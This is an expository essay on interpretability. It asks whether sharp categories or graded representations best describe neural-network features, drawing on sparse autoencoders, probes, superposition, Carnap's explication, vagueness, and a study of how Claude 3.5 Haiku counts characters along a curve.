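# Sharp Categories and Graded Representations in AI Interpretability

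## What interpretability reads from a network, and three ways to be sharp

Interpretability is the study of which information about an input a trained neural network holds at each stage, and how the output depends on that information. It is needed because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), designers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Many researchers describe what they find as a list of named parts, such as one for French text, one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for deception. Yet the quantities they measure vary by degree, and the parts overlap. How well sharp categories suit such material is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on what exactly researchers are reading from the network.

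### Activations and neurons

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer computes a list for every token. The list at one layer for one piece of input is an *activation*. We can think of an activation as an arrow. Two numbers give an arrow in a plane, three give an arrow in ordinary space, and 512 give an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions, where lengths and angles follow the same formulas.

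A neuron is one position in such a list, and the simplest guess is that each neuron has a meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red, another only for a left-facing curve, and another only for a dog's snout. Some neurons in image networks come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A monosemantic unit has a single meaning that a person can state.

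Training can produce a neuron like that in several ways. The network may have clean directions that do not line up with its neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two properties that each have their own neuron. Rotating the two directions together by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both properties, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

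Mixed neurons can also be better at the task. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one binary neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network assigns the right token a probability of 1 for A and ⅓ for the other inputs, so the loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, that probability is ½ for every input, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on both.

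The explanation that has shaped the field most is a shortage of room. It needs a little more apparatus.

### Directions and superposition

The *linear representation hypothesis* moves the meaning from the neuron to the direction. It claims that an activation h is approximately a sum of fixed directions d, each multiplied by a strength a that depends on the input:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

If one direction stands for "written in French", its strength should be high on French text and near zero on English text, and adding more of that direction to an activation should push the output towards French. The idea is older than today's language models. In word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues divide the hypothesis into decomposability, the claim that activations can be split into parts that can be understood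 independently, and linearity, the claim that each part is a direction.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, that directions represent some concepts well. A lot of evidence supports the weak version, but the strong version has known counterexamples. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

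The word "linear" is also ambiguous. It can mean that each meaningful piece is a single direction, or that the pieces add together and scaling a piece up means more of the same. Engels and colleagues pointed out this ambiguity in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). The Anthropic researcher Chris Olah discussed it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), and he thinks the second meaning is the one that matters. A concept could be linear in this second sense without being a single direction. If the days of the week lie on a circle, for example, Tuesday and Wednesday each have a direction, and so does every point between them, perhaps including midnight on Tuesday. Interpretability researchers call a curved, low-dimensional shape of this kind a *manifold*.

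A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. This is called *superposition*. (For now, a feature is any property of the input that has its own direction; Elhage and colleagues looked for a tighter definition and found none that satisfied them.) Superposition is workable because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and because most properties are absent from most inputs, so two overlapping directions are rarely active together.

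Elhage and colleagues observed this in very small networks. They trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

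That experiment shows superposition in toy networks, but it is less certain that superposition explains what researchers see in large language models. Barez and colleagues still class this explanation as a hypothesis because polysemantic neurons have other possible causes. Not all overlap is due to a lack of space, either. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) separates incidental overlap from structural overlap, where directions share dimensions because the relations between them carry information. For example, Monday's direction may lie close to Tuesday's because the days are adjacent.

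### Three directions in a plane

When feature directions overlap, the reading for one feature also depends on the strengths of the others. An example is three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Elhage and colleagues found this triangle in their trained toy networks, and Shi and colleagues work through it. The natural way to read a feature's strength is the dot product, which multiplies the activation and the feature's direction position by position and adds the results. For perpendicular directions of length 1, it returns each strength exactly. Here, the dot product of any two different directions is −0.5, so each reading is the feature's own strength minus half the strength of each of the other two.

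| Active, each at strength 1 | Dot products | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the overlap produces false readings, but they are negative, and a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them. When two are active, the right features show up at half their true strength. A researcher who counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.6 would detect the first feature when it is active alone but miss it when another is also active, though its true strength is the same in both cases. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one on which nothing is active.

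The three arrows sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the activation. For example, strengths of 1, 1 and 0 produce the same activation as strengths of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Even someone who knows the directions needs a further assumption to work out from the activation which strengths are correct. The usual assumption is that few features are active at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders

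In a real network nobody is given the directions. In 2023 two groups used the same tool to learn them from a language model's activations, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of strengths z, one for each dictionary entry:

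z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

Here W is a table of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. The decoder adds up the dictionary's directions in those strengths to get a rebuilt activation ĥ:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights, the offsets and the directions together, over a very large number of activations, to make this loss small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared length of the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation that the active features don't reconstruct. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The directions normally have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking every strength and lengthening the directions to compensate, with no gain in sparsity.

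In the triangle example, strengths of 1, 1 and 0 and strengths of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for the first set and 3.5λ for the second, so the SAE uses only two active features. The penalty also makes the strengths less accurate. When a single feature is present at strength 1, the loss for an output of z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the SAE outputs 0.9. Later designs avoid this shrinkage effect by penalising something other than size. Top-k SAEs keep the k largest strengths on each input and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, leave strengths above it unchanged, and set the rest to zero.

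Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Since then, *feature* has mostly meant one entry in such a dictionary, which is a direction with a strength on each input. Because the SAE does not produce labels, a person or another language model writes one after looking through the inputs on which the feature is strongest.

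SAEs are "unsupervised" in that nobody tells them which concepts to find. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out, however, that with any unsupervised method, somebody has to decide which kind of component to analyse before the analysis starts. For an SAE, that decision is to treat activations as sums of a few fixed directions. An SAE trained on activations that lie on a circle will still return directions.

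### Probes

A *probe* starts instead from the concept. The researcher collects labeled examples, such as sentences marked as French or not French, records the network's activation on each, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activation. The classifier is often a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation into a probability between 0 and 1. For a quantity such as temperature, the probe can be a regression that predicts the amount.

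An accurate probe shows that information is present and easy to read, but not that the network uses it. Testing for use requires changing the activation and observing the output. An inaccurate probe is even weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so the activation is the first feature's value minus the second's. Each feature is independently 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear probe accounts for exactly half of the variance in either feature, however small p is. A nonlinear probe that treats positive numbers as the first feature and negative numbers as the second accounts for 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 99 per cent when p is 1 per cent. Someone who tried only the linear probe might well conclude that the network hardly represents these features.

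SAEs and probes thus approach the same activations from opposite ends, and researchers have used the word "feature" in work on both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current senses: a neuron, a direction, a dictionary element and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). It attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes a separate confusion, that "feature" sometimes means a thing inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the internal thing the vehicle of a representation and the external property its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the same distinction, points out well-known interpretability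 papers that switch between the two.

It is safer to use *feature* for a dictionary unit, which is part of the vehicle, and *concept* for a property that a person can name or define, such as "Wednesday" or "starts with S". Whether a given feature matches a given concept is then an empirical question.

### Three ways to be sharp

People who call a description of a network sharp, or complain that it is too sharp, may have any of three things in mind.

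They may mean that the list of units is sharp, so that there is one correct, finite set and two careful researchers would both arrive at it. Elhage and colleagues lean this way when they count "cat" and "car" as features but "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" as mixtures of features. Geometry alone does not settle that choice, because both pairs of directions span the same plane and either pair can reconstruct any activation in it. There has to be a further reason to favour "cat" and "car", such as sparsity or the same features recurring across networks.

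People who call a unit sharp may mean that it has a boundary, so it is either on or off for a given input. This boundary is at zero in a ReLU SAE and at a threshold learned for each feature in a JumpReLU SAE.

People who call a unit sharp may instead mean that it stands for one concept, and that its label fits the inputs that activate it weakly as well as those that activate it most strongly.

None of these three kinds of sharpness implies the others. The neurons in a processing block of Llama 3, an open-weight language model from Meta, form a finite and undisputed list. But their activation function is smooth, so no cut-off separates a neuron that is on from one that is off, and a neuron on the list need not have a single meaning, as the neuron for citations and Korean text shows. The one-neuron network with inputs A, B, C and D has a perfect boundary but is not sharp in the other two ways.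 Its neuron fires on both A and B, so it has no single meaning. Firing on A and C, or on A and D, would give exactly the same loss, so there is also no unique way to divide up the inputs.

A representation can also have a clear name without being sharp in the other two ways. A probe for temperature has one clear meaning, but it varies continuously and doesn't come with a list of what else the network represents. The directions on Olah's circle of days are harder to list. Each has a fixed meaning, which he compares to a one-dimensional feature locked on to one point, but there are infinitely many of them and none is privileged.

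So the evidence has to fit the claim. An accurate label on one feature is no reason to think that the dictionary is complete, and a larger dictionary might still divide that feature into several (*feature splitting*). A threshold that works well on test data does not show that the concept has a sharp boundary.

### Three positions

The programme that produced SAEs treats discrete features as the units. Bricken and colleagues look for a basic set of meaningful directions from which more complicated ones are built, and part of the appeal is that someone could in principle read through a complete list. They leave open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they lean towards thinking that features have some existence beyond any one model, because they find similar features in different models.

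Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, hold that the unit is geometric and often continuous. They describe an activation as a sum of points, each from a different manifold, with only a few manifolds active at once. A single direction with a strength is the special case in which the manifold is a straight ray. This view keeps some sharpness because the list of manifolds can still be finite, with a concept's value being a position on its manifold.

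Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true decomposition of a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level, and on this view researchers should treat networks the same way. They should choose a vocabulary that suits the task and judge it by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Controlling a model's outputs may require a different vocabulary from detecting deception.

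## How vague concepts have been made exact

The view that researchers should choose a vocabulary to suit the task is older than interpretability. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed a detailed version in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where he asked how to replace a vague concept with a better one and how to judge the replacement.

### Explication

Carnap used the term *explication* for "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The first step is to clarify which uses of the old concept matter. The logician Alfred Tarski, for example, gave an exact account of "true" as it applies to sentences and did not try to cover its use in "true friend".

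According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap had four requirements for a new concept that replaces a vague one. It should be similar enough to the old concept to serve many of the intended uses, though Carnap allowed it to classify even clear cases differently. It should be exact, which where possible means defining it within a clear technical language. It should be fruitful, so that people can state general laws with it or connect it to theories that already work. And it should be simple, although simplicity only decides between candidates that meet the other requirements.

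One of Carnap's examples is "fish", which in everyday use means roughly an animal that lives in water. De Benedetto (2022), in *Frameworks, Models, and Case Studies*, works through this example with an imaginary zoo, where a visitor scores each animal from 0 (never in the water) to 10 (always in the water). The tuna and the shark score 10, the whale 9, the crocodile 4 and the lion 0. The mudskipper, which can survive on land for short periods, scores 5. By the everyday concept, the whale is clearly a fish and the mudskipper is a borderline case. The zoological concept, which Carnap called *piscis*, covers aquatic vertebrates with gills and fin-shaped limbs, so it excludes the whale and clearly includes the mudskipper.

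No cut-off on the visitor's scale could have produced this result, since any cut-off low enough to include the mudskipper also includes the whale. Zoologists got a sharp category by using anatomy instead. Their category is less similar to the original concept but more fruitful, because anatomy supports more generalisations than habitat does and also applies to fossils, whose behaviour nobody can observe.

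In Carnap's other example, people start with "warm", move on to "warmer than" and end up with temperature in degrees. De Benedetto imagines someone who compares ten buckets of water by dipping her arms into two at a time. In two of the pairs, she can't tell which bucket is warmer, and she can't decide whether the buckets in the first of these pairs are cold or tepid. A thermometer gives 15 and 16 degrees for that pair and 34 and 35 for the other. This measurement is exact and puts all ten buckets in order without using any categories, but it does not settle whether water at 15 degrees is cold. De Benedetto has to add cut-offs to make the categories sharp, and he chooses 20, 40 and 65 degrees as the borders between cold, tepid, warm and hot.

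A concept can be both exact and graded. Temperature, for example, varies continuously, but it can be stated precisely, as in "25 degrees Celsius". Precision alone is therefore no reason to force a graded representation into categories. Carnap's exactness requirement asked only that the new concept be more precise than the old one, and he said that this is a matter of degree, though some philosophers have read the requirement as a ban on borderline cases.

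A number isn't automatically a good explication. The zero of the Celsius scale is a convention, so 20°C isn't twice as warm as 10°C. The strength of an SAE feature is also a number, and researchers have to find out whether a strength of 2 means twice as much of anything as a strength of 1.

Carnap's main project in the book was to explicate what scientists mean when they say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, and he later saw that "confirms" has two meanings. It can mean that the hypothesis's probability given the evidence exceeds some threshold, or that the evidence makes the hypothesis *more* probable than it was before. With a threshold of, say, 50 per cent, evidence that raises a probability from 10 to 30 per cent confirms the hypothesis only in the second sense. The philosopher Carl Hempel had derived the absurd result that every statement confirms every other, and Carnap showed that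 the derivation relies on mixing the two senses. Both senses are yes-or-no concepts, but the first needs somebody to pick a threshold, while the second uses the earlier probability as its boundary.

On this account, a vague concept can have several good replacements for different purposes, with no single correct one. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem about it. Carnap answered that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise, so they disappear once people state them clearly. His answer is convincing for Hempel's paradox, but less so when the original question was a good one. For example, someone who asks whether a model is deceiving its users and gets an answer about a dictionary entry labelled "deception" has reason to side with Strawson until there is evidence that the entry corresponds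 to the concept.

### Regimentation

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) used the term *regimentation* for a related practice, restating ordinary sentences in a sparse logical notation. Regimentation aims to remove vagueness and ambiguity and to show what a theory assumes to exist. The new sentence must serve the speaker's purpose in using the old one, but it need not have the same meaning. Whether a restatement is good therefore depends on that purpose.

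Quine's model case is the ordered pair. Mathematicians need (a, b) to equal (c, d) only if a equals c and b equals d. Defining (a, b) as the set {{a}, {a, b}} meets this requirement, and so do other definitions that use quite different sets. Quine saw no point in asking which of these sets an ordered pair really is, because the definitions differ only in ways that nobody cares about. There is no single right choice among them, even though each is perfectly sharp. The same may be true of two SAEs with different dictionaries that reconstruct the same activations equally well, but it takes work to establish that nobody cares about the differences between them.

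Quine said that "explication is elimination", meaning that we can drop the old notion once we have a replacement. Raab (2021) argues in *Quine on Explication* that Quine's notion of explication is much narrower than Carnap's, because its main purpose is to help choose between theories.

### The heap paradox

Both methods often end with someone choosing a cutoff, and a puzzle from ancient Greece shows what that involves. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, one grain does not, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Each claim seems true, but if we start with the first and apply the third 9,999 times, it follows that one grain is a heap, which contradicts the second.

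Suppose a builders' merchant rules that a heap has at least 500 grains. The argument then fails, because removing one grain from a pile of 500 leaves a pile that is not a heap. The rule classifies every pile, and people who count the grains correctly will agree on the result. The exact number is arbitrary within the range where people hesitate to call a pile a heap, and nothing about sand favours 500 over 501. A boundary of two grains would be wrong, however, because it would count piles that are clearly not heaps.

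A vague concept can also be made exact without drawing a line. The mathematician Émile Borel argued in 1907 that questions of this kind are badly put if they demand a yes or a no, and he proposed a smooth curve of probabilities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the idea with "tall": each use of the word has its own threshold, drawn from a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that a man counts as tall is then 16 per cent at 175 cm, 50 per cent at 180 and 84 per cent at 185. For the heap, the probability drops from about 1 to about 0 over 9,999 removals, or 0.0001 per grain on average. The claim that one grain makes no difference is nearly true every time, but the small errors add up. The curve's numbers, such as 180, can also look arbitrary, but they can be estimated from how people use the word. Anyone who must act on the answer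 still has to pick a cut-off, and can base it on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Philosophers disagree about whether a stipulated line can be wrong. Some hold that "tall" already has a sharp boundary which nobody knows, so a stipulated line could be in the wrong place. A more common view is that the word's meaning leaves the boundary open, so a line can be more or less useful but not wrong. The learned thresholds of a JumpReLU SAE are closer to the second case, since training sets them for their usefulness and they need not match any boundary in the network.

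Vagueness is also different from having several unrelated meanings. "Taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" are similar ways to make "tall" exact, but the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. The neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text is like "bat", so setting a threshold on its activation won't give it a single meaning.

### Borders in the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar problem dividing the cerebral cortex into areas. Haueis (2012) points out in *The fuzzy brain* that some areas have clear borders while others shade gradually into their neighbours, and that anatomists have known about these gradual transitions since their early studies of how cells are arranged. Researchers therefore have to check whether each border is sharp or gradual.

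Haueis worries that the vagueness spreads to neuroscientists' maps of how areas connect. According to *The Fuzzy Brain*, the structure of the network depends on how they first divided the cortex. Suppose that areas A and B shade into each other and that the strip between them is connected to a third area, C. The map links A to C if the border puts the strip in A, and B to C if it puts the strip in B. If the strip counts as an area of its own, the map has neither link. Maps of functional connectivity, which show areas whose activity rises and falls together, also need thresholds. A correlation of 0.28 counts as a link if the threshold is 0.25 but not if it is 0.30.

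A diagram of this kind looks precise, but a reader can't tell from it which nodes and lines would remain if the cortex were divided differently. Researchers can test this by redrawing the map with other borders and thresholds and keeping the findings that don't change. Interpretability researchers who draw circuits between SAE features face a similar problem because their nodes come from a dictionary whose size somebody chose.

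In *Vagueness and Mechanistic Explanation in Neuroscience*, Haueis (2013) asks whether such indeterminacy is a problem for good explanations. Haueis and Margulies (2026) treat concepts as tools that serve various goals in studying the brain, an approach broadly in keeping with Carnap's.

### Human categories are graded too

It would be odd to demand sharper categories of a network than people have. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of a category various items are. They rated robins as typical birds and oranges as typical fruit, but squash as a less typical fruit. In a 1978 study, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people whether items belonged to a category at all. People disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and individuals were not always consistent in their own answers.

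Graded typicality and fuzzy boundaries are separate findings. A penguin is a poor example of a bird but certainly a bird, so typicality ratings can vary within a category whose boundary is sharp. Only disputed members, like the elevator, show that the boundary is fuzzy.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised the ratings from three of these classic studies, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They used the ratings to compare people with more than 40 open language models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters. The models had to be open because the method needs the list of numbers that a model computes for each word.

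The first test was whether models group words as people do. It used k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its cluster. The number of clusters was set to the number of human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models' agreement with people averaged about 0.45 at the input layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model of 340 million parameters that reads text rather than generating it, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

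These scores need some caution because an average of 0.45 is hard to reconcile with the input-layer results that an appendix gives for each of the three datasets separately. No model scores above 0.29 there. BERT-large gets between 0.16 and 0.27, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 stays at or below 0.03. Agreement is probably above chance, but its size is uncertain.

The second test checked whether more typical members of a category lie closer to its name, for example whether "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, this closeness hardly matched human typicality ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.15 for most text-generating models and 0.38 at best for BERT-large. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers, did better than nearly all the large models, with 0.35 to 0.44. Layers that were best at separating categories tended to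 match the typicality ratings less well. However, the test only measured closeness to the category's name. A model could represent typicality along a few directions that contribute little to the overall distance, and a probe trained on the ratings might find it there.

### Compression against lost detail

The best-known claim in the study is that language models compress more aggressively than people do. Shani and colleagues measure this with a sum of two costs. The first is the number of bits of information about an item that its category supplies. For n items in categories of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, it is

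log₂ n − (n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂ + …)/n

The second cost is the spread, the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category. The total is bits + β × spread, where β sets how much lost detail matters, and lower totals are better. (Description length, another way to price simplicity in bits, works on a related principle.)

A small example shows how the sum behaves. Take the eight numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14.

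| Division | Bits | Spread | Total at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0 | 26.25 | 26.25 |
| Low and high | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Four neighbouring pairs | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Eight single numbers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Odd and even | 1 | 26 | 27 |

At β = 1, two groups and four pairs are equally good. Two groups are better if detail matters slightly less (a lower β), and four pairs are better if it matters slightly more. From β = 4 upwards, grouping gives no gain. The eight numbers are the same throughout, so the best number of categories depends on how much weight someone gives to detail. It also depends on the units, because doubling all eight numbers quadruples the spread without changing the number of bits, which has the same effect as quadrupling β.

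Shani and colleagues used β = 1 and found that clusters made from the models' representations had lower totals than the human categories for every number of clusters they tried. They conclude that models are biased towards statistical compression, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these help with flexible reasoning.

The comparison is unfair, though, because k-means looks for clusters with a small spread, and spread is one of the two quantities in the total. The human categories weren't chosen that way. In the last row of the table, someone who sorts the numbers into odd and even gets a high total of 27 because parity has nothing to do with distance along the line, not because she is bad at compression. So the lower totals were close to guaranteed, and they are weak evidence that the networks themselves compress harder than people. Nor do they show that the networks contain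 sharp categories, since k-means put every word in exactly one cluster. Shani and colleagues also found no significant correlation across 13 models between the totals and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They take this as a sign that compression isn't what makes a model capable, but it could also mean that the totals don't measure what matters.

### Near-discrete grammar

All of this concerns the meanings of nouns, which one would expect to be graded. Sharp categories are more likely in grammar, and *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) argues that language models have learned something close to them there.

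Boleda starts from the idea that a network made of continuous numbers can still behave like a switch. The sigmoid, for example, is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Inputs of 0 and 0.5 give clearly different outputs, 0.50 and 0.62, while inputs of 6 and 8 give 0.998 and 0.9997, which are the same for most purposes. A network can learn to work in the steep middle of the curve or at its flat ends. Boleda calls a network's behaviour near-discrete when a small part of the network plays a causal and interpretable role in handling a single piece of linguistic information.

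Researchers have linked specific parts of neural networks to specific linguistic functions. In a translation model that Anthony Bau and colleagues studied in 2019, changing one neuron on the word "supported" switched the French translation from the past tense to the present. In BERT, one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) links possessives to their nouns, so that "its" attends sharply to "plant" with five tokens in between. Researchers have also traced a whole procedure in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress that name, and a third set copies the remaining name, "Mary".

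Boleda acknowledges several limits to this picture. About 90 per cent of the attention heads in GPT-2 small respond to several unrelated things. When researchers removed the heads that copy the name, the procedure still partly worked because backup heads took over, so a list of the parts that normally do the job leaves out others that can do it. In the translation model, gender and number were more spread out than tense. Boleda also concedes that her definition of near-discreteness is fuzzy.

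Boleda's evidence mostly supports one of the three kinds of sharpness, that a unit stands for one concept. It is weaker evidence on whether the unit is on or off. A writer in English has to choose between "is" and "are", so a model's output must be one or the other even if everything that produces it is graded. Some phrases can also take either verb, such as Boleda's example "a group of students", because they are singular in form and plural in meaning.

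Boleda disagrees with Shani and colleagues less than it seems. Word meaning is graded for people and looks graded in models, while grammar is closer to discrete in both. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) complicates the claim about grammar. It reports that models assign meaning to points between the representations of words, including points that match no well-defined concept. A model trained on separate words has thus learned to respond to a continuum absent from its training text. The tense neuron could also have a graded effect. Pushing it from one value to another and seeing the tense flip doesn't rule this out. A researcher would have to set it to a series of values in between and see whether the probability of the past tense changes abruptly or gradually.

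## Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A verb has only a few forms, so a near-discrete mechanism suits it. The character count of a line of text can take 150 values or more, and neighbouring values mean almost the same thing. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, tracks this count to break lines in the right place. The paper describes the count both as a set of discrete features and as a continuous curve, so we can compare the two descriptions.

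### The task and its steps

Source code, email archives and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A person can see when a line is full, but a language model receives only a number for each token, which doesn't indicate how many characters the token has.

In the study's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide. The last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten more, counting the space before it and the full stop. It doesn't fit, so the model should predict a newline, and Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, so no newline is needed.

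The text does not specify the width. The two lines above are 49 and 47 characters long, and in each case the next word didn't fit. From this, a reader can conclude only that the width is between 49 and 52. Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on prose they had rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. By the third line, it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at all of these widths. The researchers did not establish how close the model comes to the best possible inference from the preceding lines.

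To trace the computation, the researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, with a dictionary of 10 million features. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raise or lower which others on a single prompt. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, features for the lengths of individual tokens feed into features for the number of characters on the current line. Other features, active on newline tokens, represent the width of the line that has just ended. The count and the width together activate features for the number of characters remaining. Late in the model, these combine with features for the likely next word. If that word is too long to fit, another feature raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum".

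### Four descriptions of one count

A linear regression on the activations after an early layer predicts the character count almost perfectly, accounting for 98.5 per cent of its variance. This could happen even if the model didn't store the count along one direction, just as height alone can tell you how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase, although they move in three dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found that the count behaves more like a position on such a staircase, and they describe it in four ways.

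The first description is a family of ten features. Each responds to one stretch of the line, and neighbouring stretches overlap, so for most counts two features are active. For example, one feature responds at about 35–55 characters and another at about 45–65. The stretches get wider as the count rises.

The second is a subspace. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions along which these 150 averages differ most. Six directions capture 95 per cent of the variance. Two activations that are close together in this six-dimensional space have similar counts.

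The third is a curve inside that subspace. It looks like a helix in three of the six dimensions and has a more complicated twist in the other three. The point on the curve nearest the activation gives the model's estimate of the count, and the activation's length within the subspace indicates the level of confidence in that estimate.

The fourth is a set of 150 probes, one for each count, whose outputs form a probability distribution over the possible counts.

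A count of 50 shows how the features work together. In an idealised model, each feature's strength follows half a sine wave across its range, peaking in the middle and falling to zero at both ends.

| Count | Feature for 35–55 | Feature for 45–65 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 45 | 1 | 0 |
| 47 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 55 | 0 | 1 |

The two features are equally strong at a count of 50, and their relative strengths identify every count from 45 to 55. One feature alone isn't enough, because the first has a strength of 0.71 at both 40 and 50. If we record only whether each feature is on, then when both are on we know only that the count is from 46 to 54.

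The on/off reading loses less precision than the table suggests. The 150 probes have a typical error of about five characters after the first layers, so at that stage the activations don't determine the count much more precisely than the on/off reading does. The ranges are also approximate. On the aluminum prompt, both features were active at a count of 42, which is below the second feature's nominal range.

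Gurnee and colleagues checked the features against the curve by rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone. The rebuilt curve follows the original closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Ten features can therefore represent 150 counts, provided we keep track of how strongly each one activates.

### Why the count lies on a curve

One dimension would be too few to represent the counts. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to be distinguishable despite noise, so if the counts were evenly spaced along a ray, the activation for 150 would have to be about 150 times as long as the activation for 1. Networks handle such a range of lengths badly, and they regularly rescale their activations, which removes most of the differences in length.

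The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. Attention heads make such comparisons with dot products, and in one dimension a dot product is multiplication. A count of 48 on a 50-character line gives 2,400 with two characters left, while a count of 100 on a 150-character line gives 15,000 with 50 left. So no threshold on the product can separate nearly full lines from the rest.

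A circle solves this problem. Put count i at an angle of 2i degrees and width k at 2k degrees, both at distance 1 from the centre. Their dot product is then

cos(2(k − i)°)

which is largest when the count equals the width. If a head first rotates the count forward by 10 degrees, the dot product is largest when exactly five characters remain. One rotation works for every width, because the result depends only on the difference.

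At the other extreme, giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use many dimensions and make 42 as different from 43 as from 143. A small error in the count would then produce an entirely different representation.

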